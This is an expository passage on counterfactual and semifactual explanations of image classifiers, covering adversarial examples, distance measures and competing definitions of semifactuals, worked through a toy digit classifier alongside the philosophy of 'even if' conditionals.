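# Counterfactual and semifactual explanations of image classifiers

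## How an image classifier decides and what it means to vary an input

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a label, such as "7" for a scanned digit or "tree frog" for a photograph. Most classifiers today are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers that no person chose by hand. Reading those numbers does not explain why a picture received its label, so one family of methods keeps the numbers fixed and varies the picture. The picture whose label needs explaining is called the query. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the query to which the classifier gives a different label ("if only the top bar were missing, this would be a 1"). A semifactual explanation is a changed version that still gets the same label ("even if it had a foot, this would still be a 7").

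Researchers first developed counterfactual and semifactual explanations largely on tabular data. In *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning*, Kenny and Keane (2020) use the example of a refused loan. The applicant might be told that a slightly smaller request would have succeeded, or that even a slightly smaller request would have failed. A loan record has a handful of columns, each of which means something to the applicant. Much of the difficulty in explaining image classifiers this way arises because a picture has thousands of brightness values, and hardly any of them means anything on its own.

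### From pixels to a prediction

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. Each image in MNIST, the standard research collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. A colour image needs three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue), so the 32 × 32 example in the lecture slides for CS231n (2025), Stanford's computer vision course, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers.

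The simplest kind of classifier gives each class its own weight for every pixel, multiplies and adds:

score of a class = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + c

Here x₁ to xₙ are the pixel values, w₁ to wₙ are the weights of that class, and c is a constant. Making a pixel brighter raises the score if its weight is positive and lowers it if its weight is negative. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score. Johnson (2022), in lecture slides from the University of Michigan, treats the weights of a class as a template for it. The template for "horse" has two heads because a single template has to match both horses facing left and horses facing right.

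A neural network overcomes the limits of a single weighted sum by stacking many such sums in layers. Each unit of a layer, or neuron, computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies a simple non-linear function, such as ReLU, which replaces any negative result with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. Without the non-linear step, the whole stack would reduce to one weighted sum. The network in 3Blue1Brown's introductory lesson *What is backpropagation really doing?* has 784 inputs, two layers of 16 neurons and 10 outputs, one for each digit, with 13,002 weights and constants in total. Networks for photographs are far larger, and many are convolutional, which means they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture.

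Training sets the network's weights by running labelled examples through it and adjusting every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. The direction comes from a gradient, which gives, for each weight, how much the error would change if that weight rose slightly. The same calculation can give, for each pixel, how much a class score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Many methods that search for a changed picture follow gradients of this kind.

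A final function, softmax, usually turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The ranking stays the same. Kenny and Keane divide a network at the penultimate layer, just before it computes the scores. The layers up to that point turn the picture into activations, and each activation then has a weight for each class. A network of any depth therefore computes its scores as weighted sums, like the simplest classifier, but it sums activations instead of pixels.

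### What counts as a feature

Varying an input requires choosing which features to change. A feature can be a single pixel or a segment, which is a patch of neighbouring pixels that belong together, such as a bird's beak.

In other work a feature is a neuron's activation, and it is less clear what changing one means. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked up which digits activated particular neurons most strongly. One neuron responded most to 0s, 5s and 6s with a similar round lower stroke, as a stroke detector would, but random mixtures of neurons picked out digits with just as much in common. They concluded that the meaning lies in the whole space of activations and not in single neurons. A change to one activation therefore need not correspond to anything a person could recognize.

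Finally, a feature can be a concept, a property that people have a word for. The survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) gives trunk, branch and leaf as concepts for trees. Ordinary networks have no layer in which each number stands for such a concept, though engineers can build one in. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a concept bottleneck model, which predicts a set of human-defined concepts from the picture and then predicts the class from those concepts. A user can overwrite one concept and see whether the class changes. Whether a change counts as small depends on the level of feature being counted, since deleting the top bar of a 7 changes one concept but several dozen pixels.

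### Boundaries and distances

A picture with 784 pixels corresponds to a point in a space of 784 dimensions. A classifier divides this space into regions, and the decision boundary consists of the inputs at which the two highest scores are equal. A counterfactual lies across the boundary from the query, while a semifactual lies on the same side as the query.

How far a changed picture lies from the query depends on the measure. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, work with four common ones. L0 is the number of values that differ. L1 is the sum of the absolute differences. L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, which is ordinary straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest single difference. They can disagree badly, as two changes to an MNIST digit show:

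| Change to the digit | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel by 0.01 | 784 | 7.84 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| One pixel by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The faint change to every pixel is smaller than the single dot in L2 distance but nearly eight times larger in L1 distance. A person would notice the dot but not the faint change.

The distance between two images can also be measured by comparing the network's activations instead of the pixels. Poché and colleagues report that pixel distance gives some information about the data but little about the model. Two images with similar activations are at least similar in how the network represents them.

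### Why the smallest change is usually invisible

To find a counterfactual for tabular data, one chooses the desired outcome and searches for the nearest input that produces it. Oueslati and colleagues describe this search as minimising the sum of two terms, the prediction's distance from the desired class and the new input's distance from the query. For a loan record, the search might return a record with a slightly smaller loan, but for an image it usually returns one that looks the same as the original.

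Szegedy and colleagues came upon this in 2013. Given a picture x, a classifier f and a target class l, they looked for the change r with the smallest L2 size such that

f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r still between 0 and 1.

Finding the smallest change that makes a deep network misclassify an image is too hard to do exactly, so "Intriguing properties of neural networks" used an approximation. For every network and sample studied, this method found a change that caused an error but that people could hardly see. On AlexNet, then a well-known photograph classifier, the average distortion over 64 pictures was 0.0065, and the network classified all the altered pictures shown in the paper as "ostrich". The paper called such inputs adversarial examples. The direction of the change matters far more than its size. One digit network fell to 0% accuracy at an average distortion of 0.058, while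 random noise with a strength of 0.1 caused it no errors.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) account for this with the weighted sum. If each of n pixel values is raised by a tiny amount ε where its weight is positive and lowered by ε where its weight is negative, every change raises the score. The total rise is ε × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label GoogLeNet gave a photograph using ε = 0.007, which matches the smallest step in an 8-bit image. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with this ε and weights of size 0.01 (a figure assumed here for the arithmetic), the score rises by about 10.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and would typically move it by about 0.03. A table with five columns has too few values for small changes to add up in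 this way. In a test on a simple classifier that separates 3s from 7s, a change of 0.25 per pixel raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. People can still read the digits, and the pattern of the change looks to them unrelated to 3s or 7s.

Deep networks are not weighted sums, however, so the argument applies to them only to the extent that they behave like one near the query. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) lists rival explanations for why networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples: imperfect decision boundaries, the large number of dimensions, and patterns in the training data that predict the class well but do not survive small perturbations. It proposes superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so that features interfere with one another and an attack can exploit the interference. The paper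 presents superposition as sufficient but not necessary for the vulnerability. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) still treats the origin of adversarial examples as an open question.

The formula does not distinguish an adversarial example from a counterfactual. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) calls the smallest change that alters an image's class "a counterfactual by a different name". *Semantics and explanation* (2020) examines why counterfactuals explain and adversarial examples do not, if the two procedures are formally the same. The difference has to come from how people see the result. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) points out that people perceive adversarial changes as noise. Somebody who sees two indistinguishable 7s, one of them labelled 1, learns that the network is fragile but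 very little about what it uses to recognise a 7. The noise does sometimes contain recognisable features, though. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), averaging the perturbations that several networks produced for one photograph of a tree frog brought out frog-shaped features. But an explanation of one network would have to rely on that network's own perturbation, which is usually noisy and incomplete.

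An alternative is to repair the classifier. Adversarial training adds perturbed pictures with their correct labels to the training data. It partly works, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust classifiers with ordinary ones in *VanillaBench*. The most robust classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, gets 93.6% of unaltered pictures right and 75.28% under attack, while the best ordinary classifier gets 99.5% of unaltered pictures right.

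Robustness also does not bring a network's boundaries into line with people's. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) built 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust classifiers disagreed and had 60 people choose between the two labels. On the pictures aimed at a given classifier, it matched individual people's choices 48.6 to 51.3% of the time, no better than chance, while the majority view of the other participants matched them at least 85% of the time. The pictures were a deliberately severe test, and 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make them did better. Those classifiers agreed with people 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% agreement between people. Even so, the shortest path across a robust classifier's boundary may run where no person would expect a boundary.

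### Where real images lie

The other remedy is to restrict which changed pictures are allowed. Filling 784 pixels with random brightness produces static, and practically never a digit. Real pictures occupy a thin region of the space, called the data manifold, and a changed picture is more plausible the more it resembles the pictures there. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) describes two main ways image methods have tried to do this. Some replace regions of the query with regions from a real picture of another class. Others use a generative model, a network that produces new pictures resembling its training data.

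A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which turns a list of random numbers into a picture, against a second network that scores pictures as real or generated. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the picture from that list. Its training arranges the lists so that new ones also yield pictures. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it in many small steps until a picture remains. Oueslati and colleagues describe GANs as often unstable to train, VAEs as prone to blur, and diffusion models as the current standard.

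A generative model's latent space is the set of compressed coordinates from which it produces pictures. The GAN that Reznik and colleagues used takes 128 numbers and a specification of the class and returns a colour picture of 49,152 values. Searching through those inputs seldom finds invisible speckle, because the generator rarely produces it. The resulting pictures do not always look natural, but people classify them consistently. However, the changed picture depends on the generator as well as the classifier, so it can misrepresent what the classifier uses.

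### A classifier small enough to calculate with

Real networks are too large to work through by hand. The following classifier is an illustration made for this text, and no data went into it. It has three features, all of them concepts: a vertical stroke v, a top bar b, and a foot f, the short horizontal line on which some people stand their 1s. Each runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully drawn). There are three classes, 7, 1 and 0, with these scores:

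z7 = 2v + 4b

z1 = 2v + 2f + 1

z0 = 4.5 − 2.5v

The classifier has no hidden layers and computes only weighted sums, like the last step of a real network. The query has a full vertical stroke (v = 1), a slightly faint top bar (b = 0.9) and no foot (f = 0). Its scores are z7 = 2 + 3.6 = 5.6, z1 = 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 and z0 = 4.5 − 2.5 = 2, so the classifier predicts 7.

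## What separates a counterfactual from a semifactual

If the top bar of the toy 7 fades from 0.9 to 0.2, the scores become z7 = 2.8 and z1 = 3, and the classifier predicts 1. If the bar fades only to 0.3, z7 is 3.2 and the prediction is still 7. The label switches at b = 0.25. The picture with the bar at 0.2 is a counterfactual because its label differs from the query's, and the one with the bar at 0.3 is a semifactual because its label is the same. An enormous number of changed pictures meet each condition, but few explain anything. Researchers largely agree on how to choose among the counterfactuals, but not on how to choose among the semifactuals.

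### The counterfactual as the cheapest change

Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, state the usual definition as an optimisation problem. Take a classifier h, a query x and a contrast class y′, which is the class that the changed picture should reach. The counterfactual is x + δ, where the change δ

minimises θ(δ), subject to h(x + δ) = y′.

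Here θ(δ) is the penalty on the change. Many software toolboxes default to a distance such as L1 or L2, though Artelt and colleagues warn that the right penalty depends heavily on the application. *Even-if Explanations* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2024) leaves out the contrast class and accepts any label other than the query's. This can make a difference when there are more than two classes, as with the ten digits.

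In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell replaced the strict condition with a penalty. In the notation of Artelt and colleagues, their version

minimises ℓ(h(x + δ), y′) + λ θ(δ).

The loss ℓ measures how far the prediction is from the contrast class, and the positive number λ sets how heavily changes to the input are penalized. A computer can search for the minimum by following gradients, but the result may not have the desired label. In the toy example, let ℓ be the amount by which z7 exceeds z1 (or zero if it does not), and let θ be the L1 distance. Fading the bar by a small amount ε lowers the loss by 4ε and raises the penalty by λε. If λ is below 4, the search reaches the boundary at b = 0.25. If λ is above 4, any change raises the penalty more than it lowers the loss, so the search returns the original 7. Even when a search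 crosses the boundary, most existing methods cannot guarantee that the change they find is the smallest one that works.

The smallest change also depends on how distance is measured. For the toy 7, the table gives the nearest point at which another class ties with 7. The counterfactual lies just beyond that point.

| Distance | Cheapest change | Cost | Class beyond the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
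| L0 | b to 0.25, or v to 0.2 | 1 | 1, or 0 |
| L1 | b to 0.25 | 0.65 | 1 |
| L2 | b to 0.38 and f to 0.26 | 0.58 | 1 |
| L∞ | v to 0.58 and b to 0.48 | 0.42 | 0 |

The query's score for 7 is 2.6 above its score for 1. Each unit removed from the bar closes this gap by 4, while each unit added to the foot closes it by 2. L1 weights changes to every feature equally, so the nearest counterfactual changes only the bar. L2 squares the differences, so one large change adds more distance than two moderate ones, and the nearest counterfactual combines a fainter bar with a faint foot. L∞ counts only the largest change, so a second change of the same size adds no distance. The nearest counterfactual then fades the stroke and the bar together, and the picture becomes a 0. The same classifier and query thus give "if only the bar were fainter, this would be a 1" or "if only the whole digit were fainter,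 this would be a 0", depending on the distance measure, which is chosen independently of the classifier.

### Three ways to choose a semifactual

Artelt and colleagues find no universally accepted formula for semifactuals. The simplest candidate reverses the formula for counterfactuals. Poché and colleagues define a counterfactual as the closest permitted input with a different label, and a semifactual as the farthest permitted input with the same label. Alfano and colleagues also define semifactuals this way, because a decision that stays the same under a larger change makes a more convincing explanation and gives the person more freedom.

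One example is a hiring model with three yes-or-no features: whether the job is part-time, whether the applicant asks for less than $5,000 a month, and whether the job is on site. The model rejects only people who want part-time work and at least $5,000. An applicant for a full-time, on-site job at the lower salary is hired. She would still be hired for full-time remote work at the higher salary, or for part-time remote work at the lower salary. Both alternatives are semifactuals at the maximum distance, because each changes two features and changing all three would get her rejected. Both also include the move to remote work, even though the model gives location a weight of zero, because a rule that rewards every change will always add changes that do not affect the decision.

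In the toy example, the farthest 7 has a full top bar, a full foot and a vertical stroke just above 0.11. It looks like two horizontal lines with a faint mark between them, and few people would call it a 7. The problem is likely to be worse with real pixels, because the farthest input that a network labels 7 may look like static. Poché and colleagues avoid this by allowing only images from the training set.

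Another approach is to require a same-class input close to the decision boundary. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2024), in *Relevant Irrelevance*, describe a semifactual as an input that moves towards the boundary and stops just before crossing it. They also write that semifactual methods are designed to keep the overall change small, the opposite of what Alfano and colleagues require. Aryal and Keane (2023), in *“Even if” Explanations*, a survey of the field, prefer a semifactual that is farther from the query and closer to the boundary. Poché and colleagues add that the change should be towards the nearest input of another class.

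The remaining approach looks for a large change to very few features, ideally one. People can understand "even if it had a foot" at once, but not a list of forty changes. Artelt and colleagues see the central conflict in defining semifactuals as the one between making the change as large as possible and changing as few features as possible.

Applied to the toy 7, the three approaches give three different pictures:

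| Semifactual | Features changed | L2 distance from the query | Lead over the runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farthest: v = 0.12, b = 1, f = 1 | 3 | 1.34 | 0.04 (over 0) |
| Near the boundary with 1: b = 0.3 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.2 (over 1) |
| Large change to one feature: f = 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.6 (over 1) |

Along a straight line towards the boundary, every step away from the query is also a step towards the other class, so distance from the query and closeness to the boundary do not conflict. They begin to conflict when the search can also move sideways. The farthest 7 is very close to the boundary with 0, so it explains little about why the digit was not a 1. Adding the foot moves the picture a long way from the query in one recognisable step, but it leaves the 7 ahead of the 1 by three times the margin that fading the bar does.

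Aryal and Keane observed a similar conflict in real data when they compared five ways of choosing semifactuals from seven tabular datasets. Their own method, which looks for the most distant example in the same class, found the farthest semifactuals on four of the seven. On three datasets, every semifactual it chose differed from the query in more than three features. Methods that search near the closest example of another class stayed closer to the boundary, as expected from their design. The datasets had 5 to 23 features and did not include images, which have far more features to change.

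Closeness to the boundary is not always an advantage. Aryal and Keane report that Doyle and colleagues, in 2004 work on explaining decisions with past cases, argued that people find cases near the boundary less convincing because such cases are more likely to be outliers in their own class.

### Whether "even if" is a kind of "if"

In *The Problem of Counterfactual Conditionals* (1947), Nelson Goodman considered a match that did not light and the sentence "even if the match had been scratched, it still would not have lit." He took this as a denial of the ordinary counterfactual that the match would have lit if scratched. The speaker may know that the match was wet, and need not believe that scratching it would have helped to keep it unlit. Similarly, "even with a foot, this would still be a 7" means that a foot would not have turned the digit into a 1. It does not mean that the foot supports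 the 7, and in the toy classifier the foot supports the 1.

On Goodman's reading, a semifactual has a point when somebody might otherwise have believed the counterfactual it denies. Later work traced this point to the word "even". Bennett, in *‘Even if. . . ’*, a chapter of his 2003 book on conditionals, treats "even if" as the ordinary "if" plus the ordinary "even". Dropping "even" changes when the sentence is appropriate but not whether it is true, because "even" places a case further along a scale than a less striking one that speaker and hearer already accept. For example, "Even if the bar faded to a third of its strength" suits a listener who already accepts that the classifier would still output 7 if the bar faded slightly.

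Bennett arrived at the scale through an objection from Stephen Barker. Suppose that three students out of a hundred win prizes, and one of them, Smith, is the worst in the class. "Even Smith won a prize" sounds wrong here, although the news is surprising. Bennett conceded that surprise was not enough. Barker thought that "even" marks an extreme instance of a general claim, so "even the priests reject it" means that everyone in some group rejects it, including the priests. Bennett replied that no such general claim has to hold. If examiners award prizes erratically but reach far down the ability scale, "even Smith won" can be appropriate although many better students won nothing.

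On Barker's view, but not on Bennett's, saying that the digit would remain a 7 "even if the bar faded to 0.3" implies that it would remain a 7 at every strength from 0.9 down to 0.3. The implication holds for the toy classifier, whose scores change at a constant rate as the bar fades. It may fail for a neural network because, as Poché and colleagues point out, a straight line between a semifactual and a counterfactual can cross the boundary several times. A person shown one semifactual of a network could easily assume that all the milder, unchecked changes also leave the classification the same.

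The words "even if" do not reliably show whether the outcome stays the same. John Pollock held that an "even if" sentence is true only if its second half is true in fact. David Lewis answered with cases like that of an employer who will fire a worker if she finds any reason to think he drinks. "Even if he drank just a little, she would fire him" can be true even though he doesn't drink and keeps his job. Bennett explains such cases by what "even" applies to, which here is "just a little". Similarly, for a classifier, "even if the pixels changed by only 0.007, this panda would get another label" describes an adversarial example. A semifactual also does not need the words "even if". Gomes (2020) cites Lewis's sentence "If Boris had gone to the party, Olga would still have gone", where "still" is enough to show that the outcome stays the same.

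Whether a semifactual is a kind of counterfactual depends mostly on how broadly one uses the word "counterfactual". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers commonly use it for all "would" conditionals, even those whose "if" clause may turn out to be true. That usage plainly includes semifactuals. Aryal and Keane accordingly call semifactuals a special case of counterfactuals, and suggest "outcome-counterfactual" for the kind in which the result changes. In practice they call that kind simply a counterfactual, as does most of the literature on explaining classifiers.

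### Six requirements for a good semifactual

From the philosophy and from psychological work on "even if" thinking, Aryal and Keane derive six things that a semifactual explanation should achieve:

1. It contradicts some facts about the query and leaves the outcome the same.
2. It changes few features, and ideally a single key feature.
3. The change is plausible and possible, so the changed input lies on the data manifold.
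4. People find it convincing although it may surprise them, for instance because they expected this change to alter the outcome.
5. People who accept it revise their view of what the key feature causes.
6. It does not mislead. The key feature is not a stand-in for another one, the outcome survives small disturbances, the change respects cause and effect in the domain, and the result does not depend on subtle interactions with features that stayed the same.

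A program can check the label and count the changed features, but checking plausibility requires some model of what real data look like. The fourth and fifth requirements concern people's expectations and beliefs, so only experiments with people, not distance measures, can establish whether an explanation meets them. Aryal and Keane doubt that any method available in 2023 met all six requirements.

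The sixth requirement also conflicts with the search for inputs near the boundary, because a semifactual close to the boundary is fragile. With the bar at 0.3, the toy digit is a 7, but fading the bar by just over 0.05 more makes it a 1. The semifactual about the foot is safer, but it doesn't apply to every similar 7. "Even with a full foot, this would still be a 7" is true of the query, whose bar is at 0.9, but false of any similar 7 whose bar is below 0.75. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that feet never matter to this classifier.

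### Favourable and unfavourable outcomes

The loan examples in this literature mostly give semifactuals to people the bank has refused, such as "Even if you doubled your income, we would still turn you down." In *The Utility of “Even if...” Semifactual Explanation to Optimise Positive Outcomes* (2023), Kenny and Huang argued that researchers had copied this habit from work on counterfactuals, where it makes sense because a counterfactual describes a way for a refused applicant to get the loan. They consider it debatable whether a semifactual tells the same applicant anything useful. They also argue that it makes the situation seem hopeless, which raises an ethical concern if it leads people to accept a bad decision.

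One proposal is to give semifactuals to people who have already received what they wanted. For example, a bank might tell an accepted loan applicant that it would still lend to her even if she halved her down payment. She can act on this information, but the bank has little reason to offer it, since larger down payments lower its risk.

To choose among such explanations, Kenny and Huang replace distance with "gain", the benefit a person would get from the change. Working fewer hours and working more hours may be equally far from an applicant's present situation, but only working fewer hours is a gain for an applicant who wants time with her family. Somebody has to specify which changes benefit each person. Gain also includes the effects of changing one feature on other features. In Kenny and Huang's user study, people whose loans had been accepted found semifactuals more useful than counterfactuals.

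Semifactuals can still be useful for explaining unfavourable outcomes. A refused applicant who learns that doubling her income would not help can stop pursuing the wrong remedy, particularly if a counterfactual names a better one. Aryal and Keane give the example of a farmer who avoids wasting fertiliser after learning that doubling it would not raise the yield, because the soil is the limiting factor. But they share the ethical worry. Semifactuals tend to persuade people that an outcome would have happened anyway and to discourage them from questioning it, so a misleading one can do real harm.

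The argument from gain barely applies to most image classification, where one label is usually no better or worse a result than another, as with a 7 and a 1. In medicine a label can be good or bad news, but the person reading the explanation is often a clinician who wants to understand the decision, not change the patient's scan. Aryal and Keane imagine a trainee learning that a tumour on an X-ray would need surgery even at half its size. The trainee learns something useful about size whether or not the outcome is favourable.

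### Close relatives

Several other kinds of explanation also compare a query with a changed or different input.

Adversarial examples and counterfactuals have the same formula, and Poché and colleagues obtain adversarial examples by removing every restriction on the permitted inputs. A semifactual differs from both because the classifier gives it the same label as the original image.

A semifactual and a nearest example of the same class both share the label of the image being explained. The nearest example may reassure a user that the classifier treats similar pictures alike, but it reveals little about how far the class extends. In a medical example from Doyle and colleagues, which Aryal and Keane retell, a doctor wants to know why a system recommends discharging a patient with a moderate temperature. The record of another discharged patient with the same temperature is a nearest example.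 The record of a discharged patient with a much higher temperature is a semifactual, and it is a stronger argument for the recommendation.

Dhurandhar and colleagues introduced pertinent positives and pertinent negatives in *Explanations based on the missing* (2018). A pertinent positive is a minimal part of the picture's content that produces the same label when everything else is blank. A pertinent negative is a minimal addition that would change the label, so its absence is necessary for the current label. In the toy 7, the pertinent positive has to include some of both the stroke and the bar, because the stroke alone would be classified as a 1 (z1 = 3 against z7 = 2) and the bar alone as a 0 (z0 = 4.5 against z7 = 3.6). The query has no pertinent negative, because even a full foot leaves it a 7. If the bar were at 0.7, a foot above 0.9 would turn the digit into a 1, and the missing foot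 would be a pertinent negative.

A pertinent negative is a counterfactual that may only add to the image. A pertinent positive keeps the label while removing as much of the image as possible, so it resembles a semifactual that may only delete. It is also closely related to what logicians call a sufficient reason. However, a pertinent positive emphasizes what remains, while a semifactual emphasizes what changed. Kenny and Huang add that knowing which features suffice does not show how to produce a meaningful semifactual.

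Alterfactuals are the closest relatives of all. Mertes and colleagues start from the worry that a counterfactual about income does not rule out that skin colour also influenced a credit decision. An alterfactual changes only irrelevant features, and changes them as much as possible, to support a statement such as "no matter what your gender is, the decision would not change". Formally, it is the input a that

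maximises d(x, a), subject to M(a) = M(x) and d(a, B) = d(x, B),

where M is the classifier, d is a distance and B is the decision boundary. The last condition separates it from a semifactual near the boundary, because an alterfactual may travel any distance as long as it gets no closer to another class and no further from it.

The formula for an alterfactual allows relevant features to change if their effects cancel. Suppose the toy classifier had only the classes 7 and 1. The vertical stroke adds the same amount to both scores, so it is irrelevant, and deleting it should give the alterfactual. But raising the bar by 0.1 and adding a foot of 0.2 also leaves the distance to the boundary unchanged. The farthest input that satisfies the formula therefore deletes the stroke, completes the bar and adds a faint foot, even though the bar and the foot are the features that decide between 7 and 1.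 Mertes and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged distance does not guarantee that only irrelevant features changed, though they found it a good indicator in their experiments. If 0 is restored as a third class, the stroke becomes relevant, because fading it below 0.2 turns the query into a 0.

### A pixel that changes nothing

If we turn one black corner pixel white in a real MNIST image of a 7, and the network still predicts 7, is the new image a semifactual?

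Suppose we change one pixel in an image of a 7 as much as possible, and the classifier still labels the image a 7. The changed image meets the only condition that all the definitions share, since the input has changed and the label has not. It fails the definition of Alfano and colleagues, because changing more pixels would move the image much farther from the original. It almost certainly also fails definitions that require an input near the decision boundary, unless the original 7 was already close to it. Whether it meets the demand for a large change to few features depends on what counts as a feature, which the formulas don't specify. It does if the features are pixels, since only one has changed, and by the maximum amount. It doesn't if they are concepts such as the stroke, bar or foot of the 7, since none of these has changed meaningfully.

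Philosophers have discussed the same puzzle. Gundersen and colleagues ask whether you would have read their opening sentence if a butterfly in Brazil had had some extra nectar for breakfast. Presumably you would have. They say this is false if it means that the butterfly mattered, but true if it means that the butterfly made no difference, and they call the second reading an irrelevant semifactual. In *A Compositional Semantics for ‘Even If’ Conditionals*, Vidal (2017) instead treats a conditional as false if its two halves have no connection, so the sentence about the white pixel would probably be false. On Bennett's account it would be true but pointless, because a corner pixel is not far along any scale that the listener has in mind.

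Bennett's answer suits explanation best because it allows for what the listener already believes. Most people would never have expected a white speck in the corner to turn a 7 into a 1, so telling them that the speck leaves the classification unchanged fails Aryal and Keane's fourth requirement. An engineer who knows how easily small changes can fool a network might well have expected the speck to change it. For her, the same picture rules out a real possibility, though only for one pixel of 784 at one brightness.

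## Features unique to one class and features shared by several

Whether a feature is unique to one class or shared by several does not determine which kind of explanation it belongs in, even for the toy classifier. For example, a 7 and a 1 both have a vertical stroke, but only the 7 has a top bar. Under a strict rule, counterfactuals would change unique features, such as the bar, and semifactuals would change shared features, such as the stroke. Only a weaker version of this rule holds.

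### What the two terms mean

When class A competes with class B in a classifier built from weighted sums, only the difference between the two scores matters:

zA − zB = (p₁ − q₁)x₁ + (p₂ − q₂)x₂ + … + constant

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the feature values, the p's are their weights for A, and the q's are their weights for B. A feature is unique to A, relative to B, if its weight is positive for A and zero or negative for B. A and B share a feature if both weights are positive. If those weights are equal, the feature cancels out of the difference and doesn't affect the choice between the two classes.

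For the toy classifier, the 7's lead over the 1 is

z7 − z1 = 4b − 2f − 1.

The bar b is unique to the 7 and the foot f is unique to the 1. The stroke v has dropped out because it adds 2v to both scores. The lead over the 0 is a different sum:

z7 − z0 = 4.5v + 4b − 4.5.

The stroke has the largest weight here because it counts for the 7 and against the 0. Whether it is a shared or unique feature therefore depends on the contrast class.

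Many features support several classes, but not equally. If the stroke had a weight of 3 for the 7 and 2 for the 1, a full stroke would add 1 to the 7's lead. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) gives an example from a network that distinguishes beagles from English foxhounds. One concept was important to the beagle score but much less important to the choice between the two breeds, while another mattered more to that choice than to the beagle score. A concept that supports "beagle" can reduce the beagle's lead if it supports "foxhound" more strongly.

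In a deep network, the effect of a bar on a score can also depend on the rest of the picture, so whether a concept is unique or shared may vary from one query to the next.

### The world, the training data and the network

"Unique" has three senses that are easily confused. In the world, the top bar is unique to the 7 as long as people write their 1s as plain strokes. In the training data, a feature is unique to a class if it appears in that class's pictures and not in the other's. If photographers took nearly all the pictures of one bird species over water and nearly all those of another in woodland, water would be unique to the first species in the data, although it is not part of the bird. In the network, a feature is unique to a class if the weights and activations make it raise that class's score and not the other's.

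A feature can be unique to a class in the world, in the training data or in the network. These senses often agree, because training favours weights that fit the data and the data usually resemble the world. But Tariq, Zia and Ghafoor (2025), in *Towards Counterfactual and Contrastive Explainability and Transparency of DCNN Image Classifiers*, warn that a network trained on chest X-rays with doctors' pen marks may rely on the marks. The marks would then be unique to the disease in the data and in the network, but not in the world. A network can also give almost no weight to a feature that is unique in the data, such as an eye colour that separates two species in every photograph.

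The terms "unique" and "shared" explain a classification only when they describe how the network uses a feature. Two networks trained on the same photographs can weight the same features differently, so facts about the birds or the photographs alone cannot explain why the networks disagree about a picture. These facts still help in deciding which features to test.

### Testing the equation

The table applies several changes to the toy 7, each starting from the original query.

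| Change | Lead of 7 over 1 | Lead of 7 over 0 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 3.6 | 7 |
| Delete the stroke | 2.6 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Delete the bar | −1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fade the bar to 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 7 |
| Add a full foot | 0.6 | 3.6 | 7 |

Deleting the stroke does not change the 7's lead over the 1, but it turns the 7 into a 0. Changing a feature that the 7 shares with the 1 can therefore produce a counterfactual. The 0, which is the class that won, does not share the stroke, so half of the equation still holds. In any classifier built from weighted sums, a counterfactual has to change at least one feature whose weights differ between the old class and the new one.

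The part about semifactuals cannot be repaired in the same way. Adding the foot changes a feature unique to the 1, and fading the bar to 0.3 changes a feature unique to the 7, but both pictures are still 7s. Whether a change crosses the boundary depends on the size of the change, the difference between the weights and the query's lead. Deleting the bar removes 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 from a lead of 2.6, which is enough to cross the boundary, but adding a full foot removes only 2. A full foot would be enough on a 7 whose bar is below 0.75, so the same change can give a semifactual for one 7 and a counterfactual for another.

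Methods for generating semifactuals do not follow the equation either. PIECE, the method of Kenny and Keane, looks for features of the query that would be exceptional in the contrast class and changes them to values normal for that class. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) describes PIECE's semifactual as the last image generated before the label changes. PIECE therefore changes the same features for both kinds of explanation, but changes them less for a semifactual. Class-to-class autoencoders likewise build semifactuals from the differences between two classes.

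If two classes give a shared feature equal weight, changing that feature alone cannot switch the classifier's label from one to the other. In the toy classifier, fading the stroke can therefore never turn a digit labeled 7 into a 1, though it could turn one into a 0.

### Filters that secure a class

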